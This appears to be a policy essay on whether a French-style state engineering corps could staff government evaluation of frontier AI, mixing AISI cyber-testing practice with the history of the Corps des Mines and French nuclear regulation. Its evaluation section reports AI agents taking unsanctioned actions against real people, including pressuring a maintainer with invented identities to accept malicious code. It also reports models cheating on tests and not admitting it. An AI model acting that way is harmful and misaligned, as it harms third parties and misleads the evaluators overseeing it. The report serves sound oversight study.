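# Could a state-trained technical corps give governments the capacity to evaluate frontier AI?

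## What testing a frontier AI model requires of a government

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Private companies build these models, and governments want to know, preferably before release, whether a new one could help somebody break into a hospital's network or make a biological weapon. Governments mainly use evaluations to find out. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Several countries now have public bodies that run evaluations, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025.

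A government testing body has to judge products whose makers know more about them than it does. IFP, an American think tank, points out that companies keep much of their knowledge of frontier models secret from competitors, and that what becomes public tends to circulate among experts and seldom reaches officials. The companies also want the same specialists and can pay them more. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with drawing strong technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector.

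A state can address this kind of shortage by training its own specialists, as France has done with its mining engineers since the eighteenth century. Whether this could work for AI depends on the specialists' daily work, and a good way to understand that work is to follow one evaluation from start to finish.

### Getting the model and building the test

During 2026, AISI tested a series of models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a human would need about 20 hours to do this.

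To test a model, the institute first needs access to it. AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress, so it depends on the companies' goodwill, and another government can also interfere. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Access resumed after 17 days.

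Evaluators' access to models also varies. For a joint British-American assessment in July 2026, the evaluators ran the American models with their safeguards disabled, because they would learn little about whether a model could do a task if it refused. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, published the details. But in a separate study of how models cheat, AISI lacked full access to the written reasoning of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

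This first step requires people whom companies and intelligence agencies will trust with secrets. AISI's advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, open until the end of August 2026, says the successful candidate must obtain SC clearance, a level of British security vetting. Candidates for SC clearance should normally have lived in the UK for five years, and offering a higher salary does not shorten that period.

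Someone then has to decide which danger to test for. AISI at first adapted public hacking puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved on to its own networks because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. A puzzle tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. Choosing well takes knowledge of how attackers work and a regulator's sense of which finding would change a decision. Part of the programme manager's job is to turn "we should probably look into X" into a plan with milestones and criteria for success.

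Designers call the resulting simulated network a cyber range. The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets, with weaknesses arranged into a chain. AISI had help with it from SpecterOps, an American security company. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page advertising the company's services, includes the institute's thanks for helping to design and build the ranges. Evaluators also have to measure a task's difficulty against human performance. For its shorter cyber tasks, AISI timed human experts on more than a third and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. In biology and chemistry, it set its human baselines with PhD holders or professionals of similar standing, so a cyber specialist cannot simply switch to those tests.

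### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools and computing time. Machine learning engineers do this work, and it can decide the result. Evaluators measure computing time in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In the main tests of The Last Ones, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the range when limited to fewer than 30 million. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have wrongly told ministers that no model could finish it.

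| Model | Reported | Full solves | Average steps, of 32 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | none | 16 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 | CAISI |
| Most cyber-capable American models | July 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | CAISI |

Between those two dates, AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview under the same name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the later version's score as 6 of 10, a different result from the earlier version's.

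### Running the test and catching errors

Running an evaluation of this kind is a security job as well as a scientific one. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access and with some of the developers' filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in 10 of those runs an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

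AISI acknowledged that some task instructions were wrong and made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means. It also had no real-time monitoring of the test. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reassess that risk quickly enough as the models improved. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

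Evaluators must then check whether a success was real. A model can reach the goal by a forbidden shortcut, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test, and a careless evaluator will record an ability that the model may not have. Every model that AISI checked for this tried it at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Asking the models afterwards is little use, because they did not consistently admit what they had done. So staff review transcripts by hand before AISI publishes a capability result, and for its study of cheating the institute also used a second AI model as a monitor. The review is laborious. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers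 6,390 transcripts from one exercise, and such transcripts often run to dozens of pages. AISI warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that faster release schedules could leave too little time for this checking.

### Interpreting the result and advising

The count of full solves in ten attempts cannot alone establish that the later version of Mythos Preview was better than the earlier one. By a standard calculation (a 95 percent Wilson interval, which treats the attempts as independent), 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate between about 11 and 60 percent, and 6 in 10 with a rate between about 31 and 83 percent, so the two intervals overlap a great deal. AISI had a further reason to think the later version was better, since it also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had solved. The team needs a statistician, or someone with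 a statistician's training, who understands the difference between these two pieces of evidence.

The Last Ones is also easier than attacking a well-defended network because it has no human defenders, does not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and includes a route to the goal that its designers planted. AISI therefore concluded from the first full solve only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. The result could not settle whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

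Turning test results into advice takes regulatory judgment more than engineering. AISI used the April result to press organisations on security updates, access controls and logging, and referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. When models passed a harder test in December 2026, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, had to judge how much to alarm his readers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he said the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but in the same guidance told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days.

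Even after a good test, officials can hold back the results. A former American official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalled in Just Security that the US testing centre tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated.

### Skills that last and skills that expire

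Expertise in attacking and defending networks takes the longest to develop. AISI calls cyber tasks "expert-level" only if they typically require ten or more years of experience, compared with less than one year for its apprentice level. A doctorate in biology also takes years, as does developing the judgment to advise a minister. Statistics is slow to learn too, but it changes little from one model to the next.

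Knowledge of elicitation, by contrast, goes out of date quickly. AISI notes that until recently a larger token budget rarely changed a result, because models got stuck early and extra computing time mostly added cost. For the strongest models, AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of the cyber tasks they can complete with 80 percent reliability from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. An engineer who left the field a year ago, believing that larger budgets made little difference, would now underestimate new models.

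The tests also go out of date. AISI's successor to The Last Ones, called Zero Energy, had stronger defences and no planted route, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that it took five months to design, build and secure. The first time AISI used the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to manage this. However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. It also puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, far less than the cost of five months of specialists' time. For cyber tests, at least, IFP's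 plan for the American centre looks wrong to assume that evaluations, once built, can serve for many years before they need major changes, leaving the engineers free to move on to other work.

Current advertisements require both kinds of skill in one person. AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a notice with a deadline of 30 September 2026, sought people to attack the safeguards of frontier models. It required hands-on research with large language models, fluency in current software tools, and a record of papers at leading machine learning conferences, which takes years to earn. Even the skills that take years to build may not keep their value, since AISI's own tests now place models above PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. For now, people still design the ranges and are responsible for the conclusions.

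### A corps and its alternatives

A state technical corps is a body of technical civil servants or officers defined by four features. The state chooses the entrants, and it trains them in its own schools or at its expense elsewhere. In return, they accept a service obligation, working for the state for a set number of years or repaying the cost. The corps also manages their careers, moving them from post to post, and they remain members for longer than they hold any one job.

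Open-market hiring resembles a state-trained corps only in that the government selects the people. It advertises a post and hires someone whom a university or company has already trained, and that person may resign when a better offer comes. AISI recruits largely this way. A tour of duty is a fixed term in government, usually one to four years, served by someone who expects to leave at the end. In contracting, the state buys work from people it does not employ, as AISI did with SpecterOps. It then has to be an informed buyer, with enough expertise of its own to specify, check and reject what contractors deliver. A government can combine all of these, and a small corps might exist mainly to supervise contractors.

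Six tests apply to every such arrangement, old or new. Speed of build-up matters because frontier AI changes so fast. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI does not claim that this pace will hold, but if it did, models at the end of a two-year training course would handle tasks about thirty times as long as those at its start. Depth of skill is the ability to build a test like The Last Ones and to recognise when a model has only appeared to succeed on it. Retention is how long people stay once they have that ability, and it matters most where the skill took a decade to develop.

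Evaluators' independence from industry depends on where they worked before, where they hope to work next, and what they need from the companies in the meantime. AISI's technical staff include alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models the institute tests and whose cooperation it needs. Evaluators also need protection from political pressure. The months of silence over DeepSeek-R1 suggest that superiors can withhold a team's findings even when the team owes nothing to any company. Staffing also costs more than salaries. IFP budgets $195,200 in pay for a technical specialist at the American centre, or about $350,000 with overheads. A corps would also have to pay trainees during the years before they begin testing.

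## How France selects, trains and employs its Corps des Mines

The French state pays recruits to its Corps des Mines for about three years before they start their first government job. The corps began in the 1780s as a handful of mine inspectors. Its members now work on energy, industrial safety, digital policy and financial supervision, and many leave to run large French companies. The corps is the obvious precedent for a corps of AI evaluators, although its recruits spend only a few months of those three years on specialised technical courses.

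### From mine inspectors to a permanent corps

Before it had a mining school, France had a corps of state engineers for bridges and roads, the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, which had its own school from 1747. The German-speaking states knew more about mining than France did, and the Habsburg monarchy and Saxony both opened mining academies in the 1760s. Louis XVI created four posts of mine inspector in 1781, and the first École des Mines opened two years later, modelled directly on the Saxon academy at Freiberg. The preference for generalists dates from the school's beginnings, when one contemporary hoped its engineers would also be physicists, architects, geologists and good managers.

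In 1794 the revolutionary National Convention re-established the École des Mines and told it to start recruiting from the École polytechnique, a new school that gave future state engineers a common grounding in mathematics and science. Since then, recruits have received a demanding general education followed by a shorter period of training under the corps. In November 1810 Napoleon made the corps permanent, gave it the task of overseeing mines, and put it under the supervision of a council of senior members.

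The Corps des Mines stayed small, with 52 members in 1810 and 153 in 1914, and it took between two and seven recruits a year until the Second World War. It also took time to become prestigious. The best graduates of the École polytechnique at first preferred the bridges corps, and most of them began to choose mines only in the late 1810s, about 25 years after the Convention's reform. A government creating a corps of AI evaluators could not assume that top students would want to join it from the start.

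### Inspecting steam engines

The corps's work on steam boilers resembles AI testing more than its mine inspections do, because private owners were installing a powerful new machine whose failures nobody could fully explain. High-pressure boilers appeared in France in 1815. They worked at more than twice atmospheric pressure, usually five to ten times, and could double or triple the efficiency of an ordinary boiler. They also exploded, sometimes as the temperature fell or just as the safety valve opened.

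*L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820* (Fressoz, 2014) describes how France moved to regulate high-pressure boilers before any steam engine had caused an accident there. In March 1822, after newspapers reported explosions in Britain and the United States, the interior minister banned high-pressure boilers within 70 metres of housing. The Paris health council, which strongly defended industry, refused to apply the ban. Anyone could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by overloading its safety valve, so the council feared the ban would threaten every steam engine in the city. The minister gave way and asked the Academy of Sciences for a technical solution.

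A committee of the Academy that included Laplace and Ampère proposed safety devices for high-pressure steam engines in April 1823, and a royal ordinance made them compulsory that October. The *Ordonnance royale concernant les machines à vapeur à haute pression*, printed in the mining administration's journal, *Annales des Mines*, first required an owner to declare the boiler's working pressure. Before anyone could sell or use the boiler, it had to withstand five times that pressure from a hydraulic press. It needed two safety valves, one for the stoker to operate and one behind a locked grille to which the owner kept the key. It also needed two alloy plates that would melt and release the steam if the boiler grew 10 or 20 degrees too hot.

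Mining engineers supervised the tests and stamped the boilers that passed. According to an instruction in the Annales des Mines, the engineer first checked whether either valve alone could let out enough steam. He then had to visit every boiler at least once a year and press for the removal of any that had become dangerous. An owner who broke the rules risked closure. In places without a mining engineer, a bridges engineer did the work. One advantage of having a corps before the need for it arises is that the government could assign these duties immediately, because both corps already had people stationed around the country.

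The scientific work took longer than making the law. To choose the right alloy for the plates, the administration had to know how the temperature of steam rises with its pressure, but in 1823 it lacked reliable figures for high pressures. The government asked the Academy to measure the relation up to 24 atmospheres, and physicists did so with a 20-metre glass tube that they ran up the tower of a Paris school. Commissions of mining and bridges engineers drafted the instructions for testing. Annales des Mines' *Circulaire du 19 mai 1825, à MM. les Préfets des départemens* shows that the prefects received them more than a year and a half after the ordinance.

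In 1828 the administration went further and fixed the thickness of boiler plates by an equation:

e = 0.018 d (n − 1) + 3

Here e is the minimum plate thickness in millimetres, d the diameter of the boiler in centimetres and n its working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across that worked at five atmospheres needed plates at least 10.2 millimetres thick. Fressoz knows of no earlier equation that defined the legal form of a technical object. The precision was partly for show, because engineers had tested the metal at a "dark red" heat without measuring the temperature, and the administration refused to distinguish between commercial grades of plate. To allow for its ignorance and for years of wear, the administration required plates that could bear ten times the working pressure. Boiler makers were furious at the waste of metal. In the 1850s an association of steam users in Manchester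 thought a safety factor of five was enough.

Enforcement was weak. In 1827 the mining engineer for Haut-Rhin, in Alsace, reported that only 4 of the 20 boilers in his department had the compulsory fusible plates. Boiler owners broke the rules so often that judges would not convict them for that alone.

The engineers also investigated boiler explosions, which gave them a conflict of interest. The administration recorded 58 explosions between 1827 and 1848 and left only four unexplained, because its engineers worked from a short list of accepted causes: an overloaded valve, low water, bad construction or worn plates. They blamed workers for a third of the explosions, whereas English insurers in the 1850s blamed workers for about a tenth. Fressoz attributes the gap to the engineers' responsibility for the boilers in their departments. An explosion suggested that the local engineer had failed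 to keep them in good order, so it suited him to find that the stoker had been drunk or asleep. The engineers' superiors sometimes rejected such findings. English boilers and stokers may have differed from French ones, but any body that both certifies a machine and investigates its failures would have the same conflict of interest. A government AI evaluator would face it when investigating the failure of a model they had passed before release.

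Britain regulated boilers much later than France. It rejected a bill on steamboat boilers in 1817 and did not regulate marine boilers until 1852 or those on land until 1902. British engineers and legislators argued that safety depended on inventive engineers and that any technical rule would be obsolete as soon as it appeared. In the United States, the House of Representatives asked the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia in 1830 to study boiler explosions. The institute's engineers built a boiler with a thick glass window to watch the inside at extreme temperatures. Congress passed an inspection law for steamboats in 1838. Fressoz does not compare accident rates, so it is unclear whether French inspection saved more lives than Britain's slower approach.

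French experience with gas lighting gives the British argument some support. In 1823 and 1824 the Academy advised on safety rules for gasworks, basing its advice partly on the plant of Pauwels, a Paris entrepreneur whose gasholder was ten times the size of the largest in London. The rules set no limit on the size of gasholders. Officials also struck out every precaution that would have needed constant supervision, arguing that the administration could not check it. By 1835 Pauwels was departing from the rules, using the technology's rapid progress as an excuse. AI evaluators also rely on companies for information, and they could just as easily write a company's current practice into their standards.

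The corps was already working on steam when an 1846 ordinance formally extended its remit to the condition of fixed steam engines and locomotives. Bridges engineers looked after the railway tracks. The state continued to give the corps responsibility for new hazards, including civil nuclear safety in 1973.

### Selection and training today

About 18 people now join each year. Mines Paris' recruitment brochure, *Le Corps des mines*, lists ten from the École polytechnique, two from the écoles normales supérieures (selective schools with a strong research tradition), two from the Mines and Télécom engineering schools, and four people with professional experience, who attend only the third year of training. *Réforme de la haute fonction publique* (Berger, Guillou and Lavenir, 2022), an official review for the prime minister, reports that the corps' recruits from the École polytechnique always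 come from the top twenty in the school's final ranking.

The first year starts with short courses in subjects such as labour law, logistics and management accounting, and a week of geology in the south of France. Trainees then take two months of technical options, such as energy, geoscience and digital security, and spend ten months working in a company in France or elsewhere in Europe. The second year has two more months of technical options and eleven months in a company abroad, usually outside Europe. Trainees have operational duties in both placements, and recent hosts include the defence group Thales and the quantum computing start-up Alice & Bob. A senior member of the corps keeps in touch with each trainee throughout.

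In the third year the trainees return to Paris to study business and public administration for eight months. They visit companies and rural mayors, practise negotiating and speaking to the media, and spend about a third of their time writing a paper in pairs on a policy question. Past subjects include artificial intelligence in finance.

The technical options therefore take up four months, against 21 months in companies. The corps can manage with so little specialised teaching because its recruits have already spent years on mathematics and science. It assumes that a very able scientist who understands business and government can learn a specialised field on the job. In AI evaluation, that assumption might hold for the person who decides what a test result means and whom to warn, but the training would not produce somebody who could build a test like The Last Ones.

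Trainees can take a doctorate, but mining engineers have to find outside funding for it or combine it with a first post, for example at ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, or at the DGSE, the foreign intelligence service. The corps includes serious AI researchers, such as Francis Bach, who works on machine learning at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. But Berger and colleagues heard that students usually choose their own thesis subjects, which do not always match what the administration needs.

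The state can also recruit people with doctorates. They train for one year, according to *Recrutement des ingénieurs des Mines*, a diagram of the entry routes under the 2009 rules. This route would suit AI evaluation far better than the main one does, but France has barely used it. In 2020 the four senior technical corps recruited 131 people, only one of them through a competition for doctorate holders.

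### First posts and careers

Each year the corps's head of human resources chooses a list of first posts that fit the government's priorities and the wishes of the graduating class. Most new engineers manage a team in a regional office or an independent authority, or work on digital matters in a ministry. These jobs are partly technical, but on average less so than the first posts of armament engineers or state statisticians.

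After members' first post, the corps no longer assigns them centrally, but it still advises them and keeps in contact with employers. Berger and colleagues judged its career management the best of the four corps. It has a dedicated staff, is small enough for them to know every member, and plans successions years ahead so that the state does not run out of specialists in fields such as nuclear safety.

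The same planning made the corps slow to notice new needs. Many of Berger and colleagues' interviewees said it had underestimated the digital revolution, and one senior official in the field thought the state had missed a major chance to build a proper digital career track. Among engineers under 35 in the four corps, about 6 percent worked in information technology and 23 percent in infrastructure, where the state now does much less than it once did. Berger and colleagues caution that these figures are rough. Even so, a corps that fills posts by succession will tend to keep the posts it already has, which would make it harder for the corps to keep up with AI.

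France's armament engineers belong to a different kind of corps, whose main employer, the Defence Ministry's procurement agency, also manages their careers. Most begin as technical experts and then follow a planned series of jobs, including one in industry. Berger and colleagues found that this path builds skills of recognised excellence, provided that the first posts are technical and each job leads sensibly to the next. The drawback is that other ministries have less contact with these engineers. An AI testing body that wanted its staff to become better at testing over ten years would do better to copy the armament corps than the Corps des Mines.

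Their figures for the four corps also show a pattern in who leaves:

| Corps | Entrants in 2020 | Of whom from the École polytechnique | Company placement in training | Share who move to the private sector, by cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | 18 | 10 | 21 months | 40–60% |
| Armament | 32 | 22 | 6–9 months | 20–40% |
| Bridges, water and forests | 53 | 21 | none or optional | 10–25% |
| Statistics (INSEE) | 28 | 9 | none or optional | 5–20% |

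Among the four corps, those whose trainees spend more time in companies later lose more of them to companies. Four cases are too few to prove that the placements cause the departures, and companies would want to hire mining engineers anyway. Placing trainee evaluators at AI companies would be the quickest way to teach them, but a state that did so should expect to lose some of them to those companies.

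### The service obligation and pantouflage

Article 12 of the corps's statute, *Décret n° 2009-63 du 16 janvier 2009* (2009), contains the service obligation. Berger and colleagues put it at ten years, and an engineer who breaks it has to repay the salary received during training. The French call this repayment the pantoufle, or slipper, and an official's move to a job in business pantouflage. The terms may have changed since their review, because the Journal officiel (2025) published a new decree on the statutes of state engineers in August 2025.

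The repayment is a fixed sum that varies by corps. Armament engineers owe nothing, and engineers of bridges, water and forests owe €49,657. A mining engineer in the lowest grade earns an average of €68,619 a year before deductions, so a repayment of that size would be less than nine months' pay. A company that badly wanted the engineer could cover it, and the expense would be minor for an AI company.

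Mining engineers who move to business mostly do so after 6 to 12 years in post. The earliest leavers go before completing the ten years of service they owe, even if their three years of training count towards the total. By the late nineteenth century, a majority of the corps already moved to business in mid-career, while about a third spent their whole working lives in government. The corps tightened its conditions for early leave in 1985, but today's rates suggest that this did not end the practice.

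Sources differ on how many members currently work for the state. Mines Paris counts 1,200 members, of whom 700 are active in the administration. The Conseil général de l'économie, the council that manages the corps, had 882 members in the civil service in 2024. The figures are only a year or two apart, so 18 recruits a year cannot explain the difference of 182. The most likely explanation is that the figures cover different groups. "The administration" may mean ministries and their regional offices, while the larger figure may also include staff of public agencies, or engineers who are on leave in a company and have kept their civil service status. Depending on the figure used, roughly a quarter to two fifths of the members work elsewhere or have retired.

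The total is also larger than the present intake would produce. Eighteen entrants a year, each with a 40-year career, would sustain a corps of about 720 people. The Corps des Mines absorbed the state's telecommunications engineers in 2009 and its insurance inspectors in 2011, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

Six to 12 years of service is much longer than a tour of duty, and in most fields an engineer would be fully capable for much of it. The state might benefit less from AI evaluators, because AISI associates its hardest cyber tasks with a decade of experience. An evaluator who started learning at 25 might reach that level just as companies began trying to recruit them.

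### The debate over the corps

Critics have long complained that the corps draws on too small a part of French society. At the time of the 2022 review, women made up 16 percent of the corps and 18 percent of the École polytechnique, its main source. Only 12 percent of the school's entrants held means-tested scholarships, compared with 29 percent at the national school for senior administrators. Some 44 percent of the École polytechnique's entrants had finished secondary school in the Paris region, which has about a fifth of the population. The state also allocated places in the corps purely by final ranking. One student told the reviewers that it was crazy "to recruit someone for life without ever having met them."

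Berger and colleagues accepted nearly all of this but still wanted the École polytechnique to keep its places. They thought the school guarantees quality and that its name also attracts good candidates to the other routes. They proposed interviews, a competition for scholarship students, a limit of two thirds on either sex in each year's intake, and a new route for engineers with at least seven years' experience. The last proposal matters most for AI, because a talented hacker or machine learning engineer may not have been in a French preparatory class at 18.

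A second complaint is that the corps turns engineers into managers. About 17 percent of its members hold high-level posts, many of them in ministers' private offices or at the head of public bodies, and between 50 and 60 percent work for more than one ministry during their careers. Defenders see this as the purpose of the system. The public employers who spoke to Berger and colleagues hired contract staff for sharp, current skills whose supply they could adjust. They relied on career officials for expertise over decades and for people who could one day run the nuclear safety authority or the arms procurement agency. This supports both keeping some career engineers in a testing body and hiring many of its testers on contract.

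The objection to pantouflage is more serious for a body that judges companies. A 32-year-old engineer who expects to join an industry at 35 has a reason not to offend the companies in it. Links with companies begin during training. Thales takes trainees from the corps, and its chief executive, Patrice Caine, is a member. Mines Paris treats careers in business as a selling point and describes members who pursue them as engineers who still serve the general interest.

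Berger and colleagues recommended making early moves into competitive business easier, with a fixed repayment in every corps and closer work with the national authority on ethics in public life. They also reported that heads of multinational companies in defence, aviation and nuclear safety rated French officials technically well above their counterparts abroad. This is useful evidence that the system produces informed buyers, but it should be discounted somewhat because members of the corps hold top posts in most large French companies and may have been praising fellow members. The recruitment record is a stronger defence of the system. The state pays uncompetitive salaries and still recruits from the top twenty at the École polytechnique, in part because it promises early responsibility and a varied career. If the government stopped its engineers from moving into business, it might keep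 them longer but attract weaker ones.

French governments have repeatedly reviewed the state's engineer corps and kept them. A January 2009 review, available on the official site Vie publique, considered whether the state needed engineers with civil servant status at all and proposed ways to modernise the corps. One of its two authors, Jean-Martin Folz, was a mining engineer who had become a company chief. The 2022 review had to weigh three options: four separate corps, a single corps of state engineers, or a merger with the general administrators. In 2025 the Ministère de la Fonction publique drafted common rules for several engineer corps, and in early 2026 the Corps des Mines was still recruiting under its own name.

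Another official report, also hosted by Vie publique, covered the state's digital staff. It proposed adding more digital specialists to the existing technical corps and creating a new corps of digital engineers under the government's digital directorate. It also proposed better careers for experts and contract staff who never become managers, two groups to whom the Corps des Mines has never offered much.

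## French state engineers as regulators of nuclear safety

In 1973 the French government made the Corps des Mines responsible for overseeing the safety of civil nuclear power. Members of the corps had helped to create the industry they would now inspect. Pierre Guillaumat, a mining engineer, was a central figure in the nuclear programme, and two younger members, André Giraud and Georges Besse, carried on his work. EDF, the state electricity company, built the industry's 58 reactors, mostly between 1971 and 1986. The French record since 1973 is a long test of whether a state corps can police an advanced industry that its own members help to run.

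### A safety service of three engineers

Before 1973 the state's atomic research agency, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), judged the safety of reactors, including those it ran. When EDF began to build nuclear power stations, it took its plans to the CEA's safety commission because nobody else in France could analyse them. EDF's representatives attended the commission's meetings but left when it deliberated.

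The new safety service belonged to the Ministry of Industry. According to a history published by ASN, the nuclear regulator, the government created it after an accident at the Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux power station. It began with three mining engineers, according to Fugit and Piednoir's (2023) report for Parliament's science office, *Les conséquences d'une éventuelle réorganisation de l'ASN et de l'IRSN*. By 1985 the service had 170 staff.

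Mining engineers brought relevant experience to nuclear safety. A reactor makes steam under pressure, and their corps had supervised steam boilers since the 1820s. Messulam (2017), in *Réguler les risques nucléaires par la souplesse*, recalls that early ministerial orders called reactors "nuclear boilers". He joined the safety service in 1983, straight from his training in the corps. In his account, the service adopted the existing method for settling technical questions about boilers, in which owners, manufacturers, inspection bureaux and officials argued before a central commission. A diploma alone did not make someone an expert in this system, since people had to contribute regularly to the arguments until the other experts accepted them.

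The service had only three engineers, too few to analyse a reactor design, so it relied on the CEA. In 1976 the CEA's safety department became an institute with about 1,700 people. It was a technical support organisation, a body that does the scientific analysis on which a separate regulator bases its decisions. The government had considered making the institute fully independent, but kept it within the CEA because the trade unions feared that separating it would begin the CEA's break-up. A standing committee called the Permanent Group reviewed the analyses and advised the service. Its members came from the CEA, EDF and the ministries, and the head of the CEA's safety department chaired it.

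This arrangement failed almost immediately. In 1974, as EDF was starting a large series of reactors, the CEA's experts fell out with it over safety. The service had no specialists of its own and could not settle the dispute, so both sides appealed to the government. For nearly a year the experts threatened to block the safety reports that EDF needed for its permits, while EDF kept building and ignored their comments. A joint working group of about 15 specialists resolved the conflict and dealt with the reactors' earthquake safety for the next ten years. This account comes from Mathias Roger, a sociologist who spent six years among the institute's earthquake specialists. Fugit and Piednoir print his evidence in full. Roger regards the working group as a model of cooperation between experts, but the official regulator contributed very little to it.

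### Technical dialogue

The French call their method of regulating nuclear safety technical dialogue. Engineers from the regulator, the CEA and EDF discussed a problem until they agreed, and they wrote few binding rules. Foreign observers called this "French cooking". Mangeon and Pallez (2017), in *Supplely regulating nuclear risks*, used about 300 documents, mostly from archives, to study how the method worked between 1960 and 1985. They describe a "small world" of people who had attended the same schools and moved between the same few organisations. The CEA's training institute taught EDF's engineers, and the safety service had its first offices on the CEA's site at Saclay. By the late 1960s everyone involved answered in some way to the Ministry of Industry. The historian Cyrille Foasso, whom they cite, adds that all these engineers saw technical reasoning as the only objective basis for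 judgement.

EDF could get its regulator to back down in this small world. In July 1977 the ministry told EDF that the chance of a reactor causing "unacceptable consequences" should not exceed one in a million per year, or about 1 in 430 in total for 58 reactors running for 40 years. EDF replied that the recommendation was "not well founded" and in any case premature. In March 1978 the ministry gave way and said its figures were only orders of magnitude. Mangeon and Pallez could not reconstruct the whole negotiation, and EDF's objection may have been reasonable, since methods for estimating such small probabilities were new.

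EDF and the CEA also drafted France's fundamental safety rules, because the safety service had too few staff and too little technical knowledge to write them itself. France had about 30 of these rules by the mid-1980s, whereas the American regulator had published nearly 100 guides by the end of the 1970s. Mangeon and Pallez think officials probably kept technical rules non-binding partly to avoid public hearings and disputes with antinuclear groups.

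Technical dialogue had advantages. French nuclear power stations took six years to build on average, compared with ten in the United States, though some of the difference must have come from having one operator and a standard design, which would have made any regulator's work quicker. Defenders also cite safety, though reactor fuel melted at Saint-Laurent in 1969 and again in 1980, seven years after the safety service began work. Fugit and Piednoir are therefore too generous when they write that no major failure has ever come to light in French installations, which they credit partly to the French habit of sharing doubts.

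### An independent authority

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 discredited the small world. Pierre Pellerin, who ran the health ministry's radiation service, refused to share his measurements of radioactivity over France with the public, the nuclear safety service or the industry minister. Messulam was testing a reactor vessel at EDF's Cruas plant on 1 May when the radiation monitors went off. Pellerin's service would say only that the cause was not a reactor on the site.

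André-Claude Lacoste, a mining engineer, led the safety service and its successors from 1993 to 2012. He used the public's anger to build a stronger regulator. He introduced a severity scale for incidents, published his reprimands to operators, and sometimes made a problem public to put pressure on EDF. In 2002 the government separated the expert institute from the CEA to form the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN). A law of June 2006 turned the safety service into the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), an independent authority with five commissioners and the power to issue binding decisions.

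ASN was willing to impose heavy costs. In the autumn of 2016, 21 of the 58 reactors stopped for checks on suspected anomalies, despite worries about the winter's electricity supply. Roger says that between 2011 and 2018 ASN largely followed IRSN's advice, often against the industry's experts. In 1978 EDF had persuaded the ministry to give up a probability target, but it could no longer count on such concessions.

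ASN's independence did not help it find faults that companies had hidden. In 2016 irregularities came to light in manufacturing records, some of them decades old, at Le Creusot, a forge where the reactor builder Areva made heavy components. Technical dialogue depends on companies volunteering what they know, and in general EDF volunteers a lot. Its database records about 10,000 incidents a year, and it reports the 500 or so that meet ASN's criteria. Inspectors on good terms with a company's engineers will hear about many problems early, but they may be slow to suspect that a document is false.

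The reforms also made the experts' work harder to follow. According to Roger, safety reports grew from a few dozen pages in 1990 to several hundred in 2010, with annexes of several thousand pages. The language became so indirect that even specialists struggled to see what was in dispute. He blames the demand for transparency and growing bureaucracy, which the reforms accelerated.

### Cracks at Civaux

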